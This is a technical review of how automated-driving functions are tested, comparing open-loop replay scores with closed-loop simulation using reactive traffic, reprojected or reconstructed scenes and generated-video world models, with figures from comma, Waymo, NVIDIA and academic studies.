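Emergency braking rarely acts, so it has no influence on the car for almost all of a recording. Until its first intervention, the software receives the same inputs in replay as it would have received on the road, so a trigger means that this version would have braked at that moment. If the car warns the driver before braking, the replay is valid only up to the warning, because the driver might have slowed down in response.

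The replay log can be wrong after the first intervention. The function that Betschinske and Peters ran on drone footage, for example, brakes partially at a time-to-collision of 1.6 seconds and fully at 0.6. A car closing at 5 m/s on a slower vehicle would start partial braking 8 metres away. Braking at 4 m/s², it would remove the closing speed in 1.25 seconds, with almost 5 metres to spare. But if the recorded driver kept closing to 3 metres before changing lanes, the replay logs a full emergency stop that would never have happened. Engineers should therefore count only the first trigger of each event. Later events count again once the recorded car has left the scene and the function has reset.

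Lane centring acts many times a second, so replay validly tests only its first command. At 25 m/s, a car heading half a degree off the lane direction drifts 22 centimetres sideways every second. At that rate, a 1.9-metre-wide car centred in a 3.5-metre lane would cross the line in under four seconds. This drift never appears in replay, because each image shows the lane from where the human driver held the car. Replay therefore measures how closely the software agrees with the driver from the driver's own position, and cannot show what the software would do from a position its own steering had produced.

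Adaptive cruise control also acts all the time, so replay fails just as quickly when testing how it controls following distance. Suppose the recorded driver followed another car on a motorway at 20 m/s with a gap of 24 metres, and the new software is set to keep 36 metres. On the road, the car would drop back 12 metres and settle. In the replay, the gap stays at 24 metres however long the software brakes. If it keeps commanding 0.5 m/s² of braking, after 40 seconds it will have commanded enough to stop the car.

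Replay can test other parts of cruise control for a while. If the software's acceleration differs from the recorded car's by 0.1 m/s², the positions differ by only 0.2 metres after two seconds, which barely changes the radar reading of a car 40 metres ahead. After ten seconds the difference is 5 metres. Engineers can therefore check whether the software picks the right car to follow on a bend, and how soon it reacts when someone cuts in. Whether replay can test a feature depends less on how often it acts than on how soon its commands would change its own inputs enough to change the next command. This takes about a second for lane centring and several seconds for gentle cruise control. For emergency braking, it cannot happen before the first intervention.

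Replay is also easier to correct for cruise control than for the other two. If the software works from a list of objects, engineers can calculate where the car would have been and adjust the recorded distance to the vehicle ahead, which turns the replay into a simple closed-loop simulation. The vehicle ahead can usually keep its recorded motion because its driver seldom reacts to the car behind.

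### How small errors compound

A replay score for steering or path planning usually averages how far the software's chosen path or steering angle was from the human driver's. This average doesn't reflect whether the errors cancel out. At 100 km/h, a car with a 2.7-metre wheelbase whose front wheels point 0.1° too far to the left drifts about 2.2 metres sideways in three seconds, ignoring tyre slip. If the error instead flips between left and right every tenth of a second, its average size is still 0.1°, but the car drifts less than 10 centimetres.

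The average also doesn't measure how well a function corrects the car's position. Suppose a lane-centring function adds e metres to the car's offset from the lane centre every second and removes a fraction k of the existing offset. If k is above zero, the offset settles at e/k. With e = 0.2 and k = 0.5, the car settles 40 centimetres off centre and stays in its lane. With e = 0.05 and k = 0, it is 1.5 metres off centre after half a minute and still drifting. Replay measures e but not k, because the recorded car is always close to the centre, so the function that leaves the lane scores four times better.

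Software that learned to drive by copying recorded drives is especially prone to a low k. Human drivers rarely drift towards the kerb, so their recordings contain few examples of how to get back. The closed-loop failures of such software fit this account. In *Lao Siji*, a study that adapts openpilot to city driving, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran five models that had no closed-loop training through 433 simulated scenes. Departures from the road or route ended 2.5 to 3.8 times as many runs as front collisions that were the car's fault.

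Errors in speed also compound. In closed loop, the speed planned by openpilot's unmodified model fell towards zero. On another simulator, the model completed only 22% of the route on average, and its collision scores looked good partly because a stopped car rarely hits anything. openpilot's customers would not have encountered this fault since, according to Goff and colleagues, a conventional cruise-control program handled speed in the released version they tested.

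A plan can also have a low average error even if the car cannot follow it. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) attributes part of the gap between open-loop and closed-loop results to scoring that rewards planned positions close to the recorded ones, even if the steering and speed controller can hardly get from one to the next. In a more extreme case, Gao and colleagues passed their model's plan straight to the simulator's controller, and the car spun in 32 of the 433 scenes because the controller steered when the plan required more braking than the brakes could deliver. The car never spun when they put a layer of speed rules between the plan and the controller.

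### The first comparisons

Whether open-loop scores predict driving became a research topic with *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, by Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018). They trained 45 neural networks to steer from camera images in the CARLA simulator, varying the training data, network size and training method. A scripted expert controlled the throttle and brake, so the networks did roughly the job of lane centring plus turning at junctions. The researchers compared each network's average squared steering error on recorded drives with the share of simulated trips it completed.

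The correlation between replay scores and driving performance was 0.39, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Two networks had similar replay errors, but one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every trip, typically because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. Such mistakes are brief, so they barely change the average error.

Without closing the loop, Codevilla and colleagues raised the correlation to 0.77 by adding views from cameras pointed 30° to the left and right, and drives in which they had disturbed the steering. These images show the road from a car that is out of position, so testing on them measures some of the recovery that ordinary recordings omit. With only the ordinary forward camera, other ways of calculating the error gave a correlation of 0.65 at best. Adding up the errors over successive moments did not help, though it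 ought to catch a steady bias.

Another test imitated an engineer choosing between variants. Choosing by squared error identified the best-driving variant in six of 12 cases, and choosing by a score that counted errors large relative to the required steering identified it in ten. Random choice would have been right about four times.

*Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2019) compared the pass/fail results of open-loop and closed-loop tests on two steering networks. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021) added a third. All three networks came from a public competition. The researchers generated 90 scenarios in a commercial simulator and tested each network on each scenario both ways. In the open-loop test, a network passed if its steering differed from the correct angle by less than 2.5° on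 average. In the closed-loop test, it passed if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane centre. Both tests used images from the same simulator, so the feedback loop was the main difference.

The open-loop and closed-loop verdicts disagreed in 45.5%, 63.3% and 60.0% of the scenarios for the three networks. Across all 270 pairs of tests, the networks passed 194 open-loop tests but failed 150 of the matching closed-loop ones. In one scenario, the steering error stayed below 1° in every image, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres off centre. Only two pairs showed a failed open-loop test and a passed closed-loop one, both by a small margin and on a short road.

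The one-sidedness is less informative than it looks, because these networks drove badly. They failed 83% of the closed-loop tests, compared with 97% after an open-loop failure and 77% after an open-loop pass. The open-loop limit was also lenient. Ul Haq and colleagues derived it for 30 km/h, where a car heading 2.5° off course for 2.7 seconds moves a metre sideways. At 100 km/h it would move 3.3 metres. They report that halving the limit changes the counts but not the conclusion.

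They then looked for conditions, such as straight roads or dry weather, under which engineers could trust the open-loop results and skip the simulation. After more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of computing, no rule was more than 71% accurate at predicting when the two methods would agree, and the rules differed from one network to the next.

### comma's three networks

Goff and colleagues ran the comparison on openpilot, a driver-assistance system that people use. They trained three versions of its driving network, which turns camera images into steering and speed commands. The first learned only from recorded drives. The second practised in closed loop on recordings redrawn from shifted positions, and the third practised in a world model, a neural network that generates the video a car would see as it moves. They then measured each version's average error on 1,500 held-out clips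 and tested it in closed loop in MetaDrive, a simulator that none of the versions had trained in. The lane-centring tests started the car slightly out of position on straights and bends and checked whether it returned to where a human would drive.

| Training | Replay error | Lane-centring tests passed | Lane-change tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded drives only | 0.361 | 5 of 24 | 8 of 20 |
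| Closed loop, redrawn recordings | 0.369 | 24 of 24 | 20 of 20 |
| Closed loop, world model | 0.394 | 24 of 24 | 19 of 20 |

The version with the best replay score drove the worst by far. The differences in replay error are small, at most 9%, but the difference in driving is far too large to be chance. The tests were simple, and they measured exactly the ability to recover that the other two versions had been trained in. A lane-centring function needs that ability, though, because crosswinds and bumps constantly push a real car out of position.

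comma released the two versions trained in closed loop to openpilot users. Over about two months, 500 users made 47,047 trips with the version trained on redrawn recordings and had it switched on for 48.1% of the distance. For the world-model version, the figures were 40,026 trips and 52.5%. The version with the worst replay error was therefore the one people used most. These figures measure how willing drivers were to leave the system on, which is not the same as safety, and the version trained only on recordings has no road results.

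### Scores that check for collisions

Newer benchmarks try to improve the open-loop test by using a better measure than distance from the human driver's path. NAVSIM is the most widely used. The software receives recorded images and plans a single four-second path. A program then moves the car along that path while the other road users follow their recorded paths, and scores the outcome as N × D × (5T + 2C + 5P) / 12. N measures whether the car avoids collisions that would be its fault, D whether it stays on the drivable area, T whether it keeps a safe time-to-collision, C comfort and P progress along the route. A plan that causes a collision with a cyclist scores zero even if it is only 30 centimetres from the path the human drove.

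Wang, Jiang and colleagues at the automotive supplier Bosch checked whether this score predicts results on Bench2Drive, a benchmark of 220 short routes in CARLA with traffic that reacts (*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, 2026). Bench2Drive's driving score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction, for example 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for driving too slowly. The researchers collected published results for 15 automated driving methods instead of running the methods themselves. Eight of the methods had complete scores on both benchmarks.

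The rank correlation between the replay and closed-loop scores was 0.90, where 1 means that both put the methods in the same order. Among the components, progress predicted the closed-loop score best, at 0.83, and collision avoidance worst, at 0.45, probably because the eight methods had nearly equal collision-avoidance scores, between 97.8 and 99.5. In a separate set of seven methods, average distance from the recorded path had a correlation of −0.36 according to the paper, but about −0.14 when calculated from the paper's own table. Neither value differs reliably from zero.

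Three pairs of methods swapped places between the benchmarks. SafeDrive had the best scores for collisions, drivable area and time-to-collision, but it ranked third on NAVSIM and fifth in closed loop. Wang, Jiang and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution. Driving slightly too slowly for four seconds lowers the NAVSIM score by about 2%, but over a whole route it can mean missing a green light, falling behind schedule and getting repeated penalties for slow driving. They propose this "snowball effect" as a possible mechanism but did not test it.

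With eight methods, a correlation of 0.90 is compatible with a true value from about 0.5 to 0.98. The closed-loop scores come mostly from single runs, which vary by about 5 points, and the swapped pairs were only 6 to 9 points apart. The methods also differ in their sensors, training data and size, as the researchers point out, so the study cannot show what causes the agreement.

*Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), lists both scores for three methods that are missing from the eight pairs. Adding them lowers the correlation from 0.90 to about 0.63. One of the three, EvaDrive, has the highest NAVSIM score of all (94.9) but a poor closed-loop score (64.96). Nobody has checked that these three methods used the same configuration on both benchmarks, as Wang, Jiang and colleagues tried to do for theirs, so the lower correlation is also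 provisional.

Gao and colleagues ran six models themselves, which avoids mismatched configurations. Their closed-loop test used AlpaSim, a simulator that NVIDIA built from real recordings, and scored each model from 0 to 1.

| Model | Trained in AlpaSim | NAVSIM score (open loop) | AlpaSim score (closed loop) | Scenes scored zero, of 433 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | No | 93.7 | 0.349 | 217 |
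| WA-JEPA | No | 91.7 | 0.331 | 245 |
| AutoVLA | No | 89.5 | 0.185 | 299 |
| py123d_garage | Yes | 88.6 | 0.774 | 63 |
| Lao Siji | Yes | 88.5 | 0.907 | 35 |
| openpilot, unmodified | No | 82.0 | 0.377 | 247 |

The two models that had trained in AlpaSim scored far higher there than the others, despite middling NAVSIM scores. Some of their lead probably comes from having trained on the simulator's images, which is why Gao and colleagues declined to calculate a correlation from the six models. Among the other four, the model with the lowest NAVSIM score did as well in AlpaSim as the one with the highest. However, the low-scoring model used the team's layer of speed rules, and without that layer it scored 0.245 in AlpaSim.

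### Agreement within one model family

The best evidence for open-loop scores comes from Waymo, the American robotaxi company. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained 84 versions of one network on 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. The versions differed only in size and amount of training. Each predicted how the car and the road users around it would move, and its open-loop loss measured how far those predictions were from their actual movements. As the computing power used for training rose, the loss fell smoothly, following a power law that flattens towards a constant.

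The team then let networks from this series drive in 30-second simulated scenarios where some road users followed recordings and others reacted. The number of failed scenarios fell along the same kind of curve. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a similar pattern outside Waymo, where closed-loop results improve with more training data and flatten after about 20,000 scenes.

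Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found no such agreement because they compared models that differed in many ways at once. The Bosch team makes the stronger claim that the relationship does not hold across different designs, but Waymo's experiment covered only one design, so it cannot show that.

Two features of the experiment favour agreement. First, the team tuned the networks before the test so that they all drove about equally assertively, which removes the kind of difference that may have lowered SafeDrive's rank. Second, a scenario counts as failed if the car causes a collision or travels significantly further or less far than the human driver did. A network that predicts human driving better will almost inevitably do better on the distance conditions. The result would be stronger evidence about safety if the report gave the collisions separately.

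### What replay scores are good for

Replay is much faster than closed-loop simulation, in which a single scenario took Ul Haq and colleagues up to half an hour on a desktop computer. Yang and colleagues consider open-loop scores supporting evidence rather than proof of good driving, but credit them with low cost and reproducibility.

Replay also uses real images, whereas simulated ones can mislead. When Ul Haq and colleagues matched simulated clips with similar real ones, one of their networks had clearly larger steering errors on the simulated clip in a third of the 92 pairs. A closed-loop simulation would have shown failures caused by the graphics rather than by the network. Replay scores are biased too, because they depend on the choice of dataset.

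A bad replay score is more informative than a good one. *DriveE2E* (2025) tested five models on varied and difficult traffic, in both open-loop replay and closed-loop simulation, and the model with the largest open-loop error also drove worst in closed loop. Engineers can reject a version that scores badly in replay without running it in simulation.

Replay scores can also rank close variants of the same software, such as a larger and a smaller version of one network. Waymo's result is the main evidence for this. The ranking becomes unreliable when the difference between the variants is small or concerns recovery. Neither replay nor closed-loop testing clearly separated two of NVIDIA's models, which had average errors of 0.911 and 0.916 metres on difficult recordings and closed-loop scores of 1.50 ± 0.13 and 1.37 ± 0.10, with overlapping uncertainty ranges.

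Choosing the variant with the best replay score can make the driving worse. When Gao and colleagues trained one version of their model for longer on recorded human driving, it had the smallest open-loop error of its group but caused the largest increase in scenes with at-fault collisions or road departures. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) describes a related risk, that fine-tuning a model to raise its open-loop score can increase progress but reduce safety margin. A team that uses replay to choose between versions is safer if it adds off-centre camera views, as Codevilla and colleagues did, and keeps the replay score out of training.

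All of these correlations concern steering and path planning. For emergency braking, engineers look at individual triggers rather than an average distance, and the recording matches what the car would have encountered up to the first trigger. A replay count of false activations therefore doesn't need a correlation study to justify it, but it does need enough varied kilometres and a sound way to decide which activations were false.

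## Turning recorded drives into simulations that respond

When the simulated car departs from the recorded drive, the recording no longer shows what its cameras would have captured or what other road users would have done. Engineers can fill both gaps with models, which turns the recording into a closed-loop test. They can leave the other road users on their recorded paths or move them with a traffic model. They can produce the missing images by redrawing the recorded scene from a new position or by generating them with a neural network. A simulator usually combines one way of moving traffic with one way of making images. The table lists the methods in order of how much of the simulation is invented rather than recorded.

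| Method | Taken from the recording | Supplied by a model | Typical wrong result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic | Road, and the paths and speeds of other road users | Motion of the tested car | A following car drives into a tested car that braked |
| Reactive traffic | Road, starting positions, often the routes | Decisions of other road users | Following cars avoid a collision that real drivers might not |
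| Re-rendered scenes | Surfaces that the cameras captured | Views from places the car never was | Smears and holes mislead the perception software |
| World models | A few seconds of video, sometimes a map | Every later image | The video shows a smaller movement than the car made |

### Recorded traffic around a simulated car

In the simplest closed-loop test, only the tested car can depart from the recording. A vehicle model turns the software's commands into motion, and everyone else repeats the recorded drive. *DriveE2E* uses this arrangement for its benchmark because the other paths come from real people and every run is repeatable. But the other drivers behave as if the tested car were still where the recorded car was.

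Suppose the tested car travels at 25 m/s (90 km/h) with another car 37.5 metres behind, a gap of one and a half seconds. The tested car brakes at 4 m/s² in the simulation, but the car behind keeps its recorded speed, because its driver had no reason to slow down during the original drive. After 4.3 seconds it hits the tested car at a relative speed of 62 km/h. This crash is a false failure, because a real driver who braked equally hard one second later would have stopped 12.5 metres short.

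Such failures are common. *AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared recorded with reactive traffic over 656 simulated drives. With recorded traffic, 195 drives had a collision that was not the tested car's fault, usually from behind, compared with nine with reactive traffic. Recorded traffic also hid some collisions that the tested car did cause. One likely reason is that when the car falls behind its recorded position, the vehicles it should have had to deal with have already driven on.

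Benchmarks usually handle false failures by not counting them. Li and colleagues do not blame the tested car if it was stationary or if a faster vehicle hit it from behind. This rule is reasonable for ranking driving networks but would be bad for testing emergency braking. If the function stops the car for a metal bridge and the vehicle behind hits the stopped car, the collision would not count, and the test would miss the false activation it should find.

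Counting every rear collision is also misleading. NVIDIA compared two of its driving models in its simulator AlpaSim and found collisions in 6.9% of runs with one and 4.2% with the other. Rear collisions accounted for most of the difference, at 5.3% of runs with the first model and 3.0% with the second. AlpaSim normally replays traffic as recorded, so part of the improvement may have come only from the second model keeping closer to the recorded speed.

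The mismatch grows with time, so short simulations are more reliable than long ones. *Sim2Val* (2025) took events from road tests of a driving system, replayed two seconds of each log and simulated the next eight in closed loop. Measures such as average lane-centring error and distance to the nearest road user correlated strongly between the simulated and real drives. This is direct evidence from real cars, but it covers only junctions, bends and ordinary stops, not emergencies.

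### Traffic that reacts

Reactive traffic replaces the recorded behaviour with a rule or a learned model. A common rule is the Intelligent Driver Model, which sets a car's acceleration from its speed v, its gap s to the vehicle ahead and the closing speed Δv:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²], where s* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

Here v₀ is the speed the driver would choose on an empty road, s₀ the gap at a standstill, T the preferred time gap, a the maximum acceleration and b a comfortable braking rate. The car brakes when its desired gap, s*, is clearly larger than its actual gap. With s₀ = 2 m, T = 1.5 s, a = 1.5 m/s² and b = 2 m/s², the desired gap for a car at 25 m/s is about 40 metres behind a vehicle at the same speed, but 68 metres behind one that is 4 m/s slower. The following car in the earlier example would therefore brake hard within a second.

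In the simulator of Li and colleagues, each vehicle keeps its recorded path and speed until something blocks it. It then brakes by this rule and later returns to its recorded timetable. Under the basic rule, simulated drivers react instantly and are never distracted, so a needless emergency stop that could cause a rear-end crash on a real motorway will often end harmlessly in the simulation. The rule therefore understates the danger of a false activation, whereas plain replay overstates it because recorded vehicles cannot react. Collisions fell from 195 to nine when the vehicles could respond, so the replay caused most of them. How many real drivers would have hit the car is still unknown, because nobody checked the simulated reactions against real ones.

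Li and colleagues fitted their simulated pedestrians to real behaviour. A pedestrian near the kerb steps out with a probability that depends on the gap to the approaching car, the time spent waiting, the presence of a crossing and whether the car is yielding. They estimated the weight of each factor from recorded crossings, except for yielding, whose weight they assumed because the recordings contained too few cases. This gap is a problem for testing pedestrian emergency braking, because that function makes the car yield.

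Learned traffic models also have settings, which can greatly change the test results. In *Apollo World* (2026), simulated drivers that respond to the tested car raised the share of ordinary scenes without a collision from 92.32% to 98.94%. On scenes chosen for dense interaction, the tested car collided in 3.8% of runs at the default setting, 2.1% with the other drivers at their most cautious and 15.6% with them at their most aggressive. Such a simulator can compare two software versions at the same setting, but its collision rate is a poor guide to the rate on real roads until someone matches the setting to how drivers in a particular place behave.

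### Redrawing the recorded image

Software that works from camera images needs new images as well as new traffic. For years, comma trained openpilot with image reprojection, which starts from a depth map that estimates how far away the surface in each pixel is. The program uses the map to place every pixel in space, moves the virtual camera to where the simulated car would be and projects the points back into a flat image. It then fills any holes with invented detail. The rest of the image keeps the real road's colours and textures, but the accuracy of its geometry depends on the depth estimates.

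Goff and colleagues list six limits of the method. The scene is static, so a neighbouring driver does not react when the simulated car swerves towards him. The depth map contains errors. The program has to invent regions hidden from the real camera. Reflections and headlight beams stay where they were, which looks especially wrong at night. The range is short, usually under 4 metres. The flaws in the image depend on how far the program has shifted the camera, and a driving network can learn to exploit this.

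The depth errors help explain the short range. If the software estimates that a parked car 20 metres away is 22 metres away, a sideways shift of 1 metre puts the car 9 centimetres out of place in the new image, and a shift of 4 metres puts it 36 centimetres out. The error grows in proportion to the shift, and so does the area that the software has to fill in.

The sixth limit is the most dangerous for training. If a shift to the left always leaves a smear along the edge of nearby objects, the network can learn to steer right whenever it detects the smear. It will then recover well in the simulator but badly on the road, where there are no smears. To counter this, comma added noise inside the network so that its image-processing part could pass only about 700 bits of information to the part that steers. That leaves room for the position of the lane but less for subtle image flaws.

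### Scenes rebuilt in three dimensions

Neural reconstruction combines many recorded images into one model of the scene. A neural radiance field is a network trained to give the colour and density at every point in space. A program calculates each pixel by adding up these values along a line of sight. Gaussian splatting represents the scene as a very large number of small translucent blobs, which a computer can draw much faster. Both usually model the road and each vehicle separately, so engineers can move or delete a car. Views near the recorded path are good because the cameras covered those surfaces, but views further away blur and tear.

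Other vehicles are especially hard to draw because the recording may show only one side of them. *RECAST* (2026) placed cars that cut in, approached head-on or stood facing the tested car, and drew them by different methods. With the same driving software and settings, the outcome changed depending on how the other car was drawn. An engineer who finds a crash in such a simulator therefore has to check whether it was caused by the driving software or by the way the other car was drawn.

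#### Collision tests modelled on Euro NCAP

*NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues, 2024) used neural reconstruction to run tests that would be unsafe with passengers on board. Its scenarios imitate those of Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety. The team took 14 drives from the public nuScenes dataset and changed one recorded vehicle's behaviour so that it stood in the tested car's lane, drove towards that car in the wrong lane or crossed its path from the side. If the tested car did not react, the two would collide after about four seconds. The team ran each scenario 100 times with small random changes to the other vehicle's position, angle and speed.

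They tested two published driving networks, UniAD and VAD, which turn camera images into a planned path. UniAD normally includes a correction step that pushes the planned path away from predicted obstacles. The team ran both networks with and without such a step. For comparison, they wrote a simple rule that braked for any object the networks detected ahead within two seconds' travel.

| Share of runs with a collision | Stationary | Oncoming | Crossing | Average |
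|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, without correction step | 87.8% | 98.4% | 79.6% | 88.6% |
| UniAD, as published | 34.8% | 92.4% | 78.8% | 68.7% |
| VAD, as published | 96.2% | 99.6% | 81.6% | 92.5% |
| VAD, with correction step added | 28.7% | 73.6% | 49.8% | 50.7% |
| Braking rule on UniAD's detections | 9.6% | 100% | 100% | 69.9% |

The widely quoted crash rates of 89% and 93% are for the networks' own plans. UniAD as its developers published it crashed in 69% of runs, which is still alarming. Poor images do not explain the crashes in the stationary scenario, because the braking rule avoided 90% of them using the same network's detections from the same images. The test does not exclude poor images as a cause in the other two scenarios, where the car always crashed under the braking rule. Braking cannot prevent a head-on collision with a car that keeps coming, and the rule reacted to crossing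 vehicles only once they were almost in front.

Ljungbergh and colleagues also tested the networks on real and reconstructed images from the 14 original drives. They measured object detection by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a network finds more objects and reports fewer false ones. UniAD scored 0.490 on real images and 0.489 on reconstructed ones, while VAD's score fell from 0.449 to 0.413. Li and colleagues later got much worse results for the same simulator on 17 other scenes.

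| Images | UniAD, on the recorded path | UniAD, 3 m to the side | VAD, on the recorded path | VAD, 3 m to the side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.380 | – | 0.202 | – |
| NeuroNCAP | 0.125 | 0.104 | 0.056 | 0.043 |
| HUGSIM | 0.241 | 0.197 | 0.111 | 0.068 |
| AETHER | 0.265 | 0.242 | 0.170 | 0.149 |

The two checks differ in their scenes and scores, and Ljungbergh and colleagues left out pedestrians, which their renderer cannot draw properly. The second check also comes from a team with a competing simulator. Even so, UniAD's detection score fell 30% on that team's own simulated images of the recorded path, and only a further 9% when the car was moved 3 metres to the side.

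AETHER marks each moment of a simulated drive as trustworthy if the car is within a set sideways distance of its recorded path and has turned no more than 10° away from it. Li and colleagues choose that distance for each network by measuring how fast its detection score falls as the car moves sideways. Engineers can use the mark to check whether a crash happened where the images were still usable. But AETHER compares each view with reconstructed images on the recorded path, not with real ones, so the mark does not reflect the 30% loss.

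NeuroNCAP's vehicle model leaves out friction, delays and suspension, and the other car never reacts. That last simplification matches Euro NCAP's track tests, where the target follows a script. The missing friction matters more for emergency braking, because stopping distance determines whether the car hits a stationary target. Ljungbergh and colleagues recommend treating a pass as necessary but not sufficient for good driving, which seems right.

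#### Simple turns

In *LaWanle* (November 2026), Gao, Gao and colleagues extracted 269 right-angle turns from three simulators built from recorded drives: 57 from AlpaSim, 113 from Odyssey and 99 from HUGSIM. A human driver had made each turn in the original drive. They tested six published driving networks and an openpilot model that they had trained further in AlpaSim. A turn failed if the car caused a collision, left the road, missed the turn, stalled or never got to the junction.

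The networks did much worse in closed loop than on NAVSIM, the open-loop benchmark, where the four networks with results planned 86–95% of turns correctly. In closed loop, the six published networks passed 36% of turns on average, and the best single result was 68%. Replays of the human drives passed 88–100%. Few failures involved traffic, and at-fault collisions with other vehicles ended about a tenth of the failed turns. Most often the car ran off the road or hit something beside it.

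To find out why, the team started the HUGSIM turns from eight slightly different positions. Most networks passed 23–41% of the turns from some positions but failed the same turns from others. The passing and failing runs looked alike until the car entered the junction, where a small heading error grew in the failing runs. Rotating the car by 4° at the entry made three networks fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they had passed, while moving it 5 centimetres sideways caused one failure in 176 runs. A car heading 4° off course moves 7 centimetres sideways per metre travelled, or about a metre over 15 metres.

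The reverse experiment is more convincing. The team took failed turns and rotated each plan by the car's heading error before the controller received it. This made 36 of the 71 turns succeed, compared with three for rotations of the same size in random directions. The networks could plan the turn, but they corrected too weakly for small errors caused by their own driving.

Reconstructed images had no large effect on the recorded path, where one network's plans went wrong on four or five of 182 frames whether the images were real or reconstructed. They could still have a large effect at the unusual camera angles of a failing turn. The rest of the simulator also mattered. The team's own model drove twelve Odyssey turns cleanly, but only six after the researchers replaced the program that converts plans into steering. Five of the seven models had a simulator on which their developers had trained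 them or reported results, and they passed 64% of the turns there and 36% on the others.

For driver assistance, the mechanism of the failures matters more than their rate. The standard openpilot model passed only 19% of the turns in AlpaSim, 11% in Odyssey and 3% in HUGSIM, but comma designed it to keep a lane and leaves junctions to the driver. Further training raised these figures to 76%, 56% and 47%. No real car repeated the turns under the networks' control, so the study shows that they failed in three simulators, but not how often they would fail on the road.

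### Worlds generated frame by frame

A world model generates each new camera image from the preceding images and the car's movement. It uses no depth map, so it avoids depth errors and the holes that reprojection leaves. Because it has learned from video how scenes change, it can move reflections and headlight beams plausibly and make other cars move. In principle, the simulated car can move any distance from the recording. However, the model predicts everything after the starting video.

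Goff and colleagues used a model that was trained on up to 400,000 one-minute clips and generated five images a second. They gave it two seconds of real video, plus one second from later in the recorded drive. Without the later video, nothing pushed the model to bring the car back to a sensible path if it strayed, so a driving system could not learn recovery from it.

The anchor is useful for training, but it would invalidate many tests. In comma's examples, generated scenes change to fit the known future, and in one a traffic light turns green. If the recorded driver crossed on green four seconds later, the model is biased toward generating a green light whatever the tested software does. A recorded future without a crash likewise biases the scene against a crash.

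World models also drift, because each generated image becomes an input for the next and errors accumulate. To counter this, comma added noise to the past images in 30% of training samples, so the model learned to continue from imperfect ones. Short runs also limit drift. The version described in *openpilot 0.11* simulates at most seven seconds at a time, which is long enough to practise a correction but too short to reveal a slow bias in lane centring. A car that moves sideways at 5 centimetres a second is only 35 centimetres off centre when the run ends.

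Generated video can also show a different movement from the one commanded. Goff and colleagues commanded a sideways shift of half a metre in 1,500 runs and measured the shift in the generated video. The car moved in the right direction, but not far enough. A lane-centring function tested this way would receive images showing a smaller error than it had made. Later versions follow commands better, although comma still uses reprojection as the exact reference when it demonstrates a shift of 1 metre.

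Dangerous movements are harder still to simulate, because people rarely record them. Yang, Chitta and colleagues found in *ReSim* (2025) that models trained only on human driving tend to show a safe outcome even when told to drive off the road. To correct this, they added 88,000 clips from the CARLA simulator, some of them with random steering and speed. They then measured how far the generated video departed from the commanded path on 540 real scenes from Waymo's public dataset, using normal human movements. The error was 0.86, compared with 1.18 without the CARLA clips, 1.89 for an earlier model called Vista and 0.58 for real video, the best attainable score. For dangerous movements, which testers need when looking for missed activations, they had only people's votes on which video looked more realistic and followed the path better.

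NVIDIA's OmniDreams is a world model that only draws the images, while AlpaSim keeps track of the tested car and the traffic. OmniDreams is guided by a simplified picture of the scene, a text description and the previous frames. A text prompt can turn a clear day into a snowstorm. Because AlpaSim tracks the vehicles' positions, it can detect a collision between two of them even if the image is misleading.

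To show that OmniDreams gives sound results, NVIDIA ran four driving models through 501 scenes, first with images from its neural reconstruction method and then with generated ones. The models ranked in the same order both times. This shows that the two simulators, which shared their traffic and vehicle physics, agree with each other, but the test included no real car. Three of the four were the same model with four, two and one cameras, and most engineers would have guessed their order. The top-ranked model had been trained from OmniDreams, although it also came first with the reconstructed images.

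The Chinese electronics and car company Xiaomi compared a world model with real vehicles in *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026). The model ranked six versions of a driving policy much as road tests did, with absolute correlations of 0.88 and 0.84 on two measures. This is better evidence than agreement with another simulator, but with only six versions, a correlation of 0.88 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.24 to 0.99.

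The most practical use at present may be investigating a single failure. *X-World 1.6* (2026) describes a method that starts with the recording from just before the event, so that the software has time to perceive the scene, and then lets the world model continue in closed loop. If the old software repeats its mistake, engineers can try a new version on the same event. This could help with false activations that occur once and leave only one log. But a fix that works in the generated scene may not work on the road, and the supporting road evidence so far consists of test drivers' impressions.

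### What comma's road results show

The 500 drivers in comma's 2025 trial used its two simulator-trained versions for about half of the distance they drove but a much smaller share of the time (27.63% for the reprojection-trained version and 29.92% for the world-model one). By these figures, cars travelled about two and a half times as fast with the system on as with it off, so people used it mainly on fast roads. The results are therefore little evidence of how the versions perform on town streets, where the simulators have to deal with more parked cars, pedestrians and sharp bends.

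The trial shows that steering learned in simulation can work well enough on real roads for people to keep it switched on. It is weaker evidence that one simulator is better than the other. The share of distance driven with the system on was only 4.4 percentage points higher for the world-model version, and Goff and colleagues don't report how they assigned the versions to drivers or how much use varied between drivers. Weather, holidays or a few people with long commutes could account for some of the difference. They also don't report the number of interventions or near misses.

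The trial covered only steering. In March 2026 comma released openpilot 0.11, whose driving model learned both steering and speed from video and plans generated entirely by a world model. The previous version still used reprojected video. According to *openpilot 0.11*, the old simulator could represent only small changes of speed, so the driving model saw few examples of speeding up or slowing down to a sensible speed and did not reliably hold a reasonable speed on motorways. The new world model has 2 billion parameters and was trained on 2.5 million minutes of driving.

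comma tested the new policy by starting it at different speeds on an empty simulated motorway and checking whether it settled at a suitable one. It also reports that users of its early test version now choose the learned speed control more often than the conventional one. These are people who volunteered to try unfinished software, so their preference is encouraging but not a measure of safety. comma also expects that a policy much smaller than its simulator will not learn to exploit the simulator's flaws. That is a plausible hypothesis, and the road results do not test it directly.

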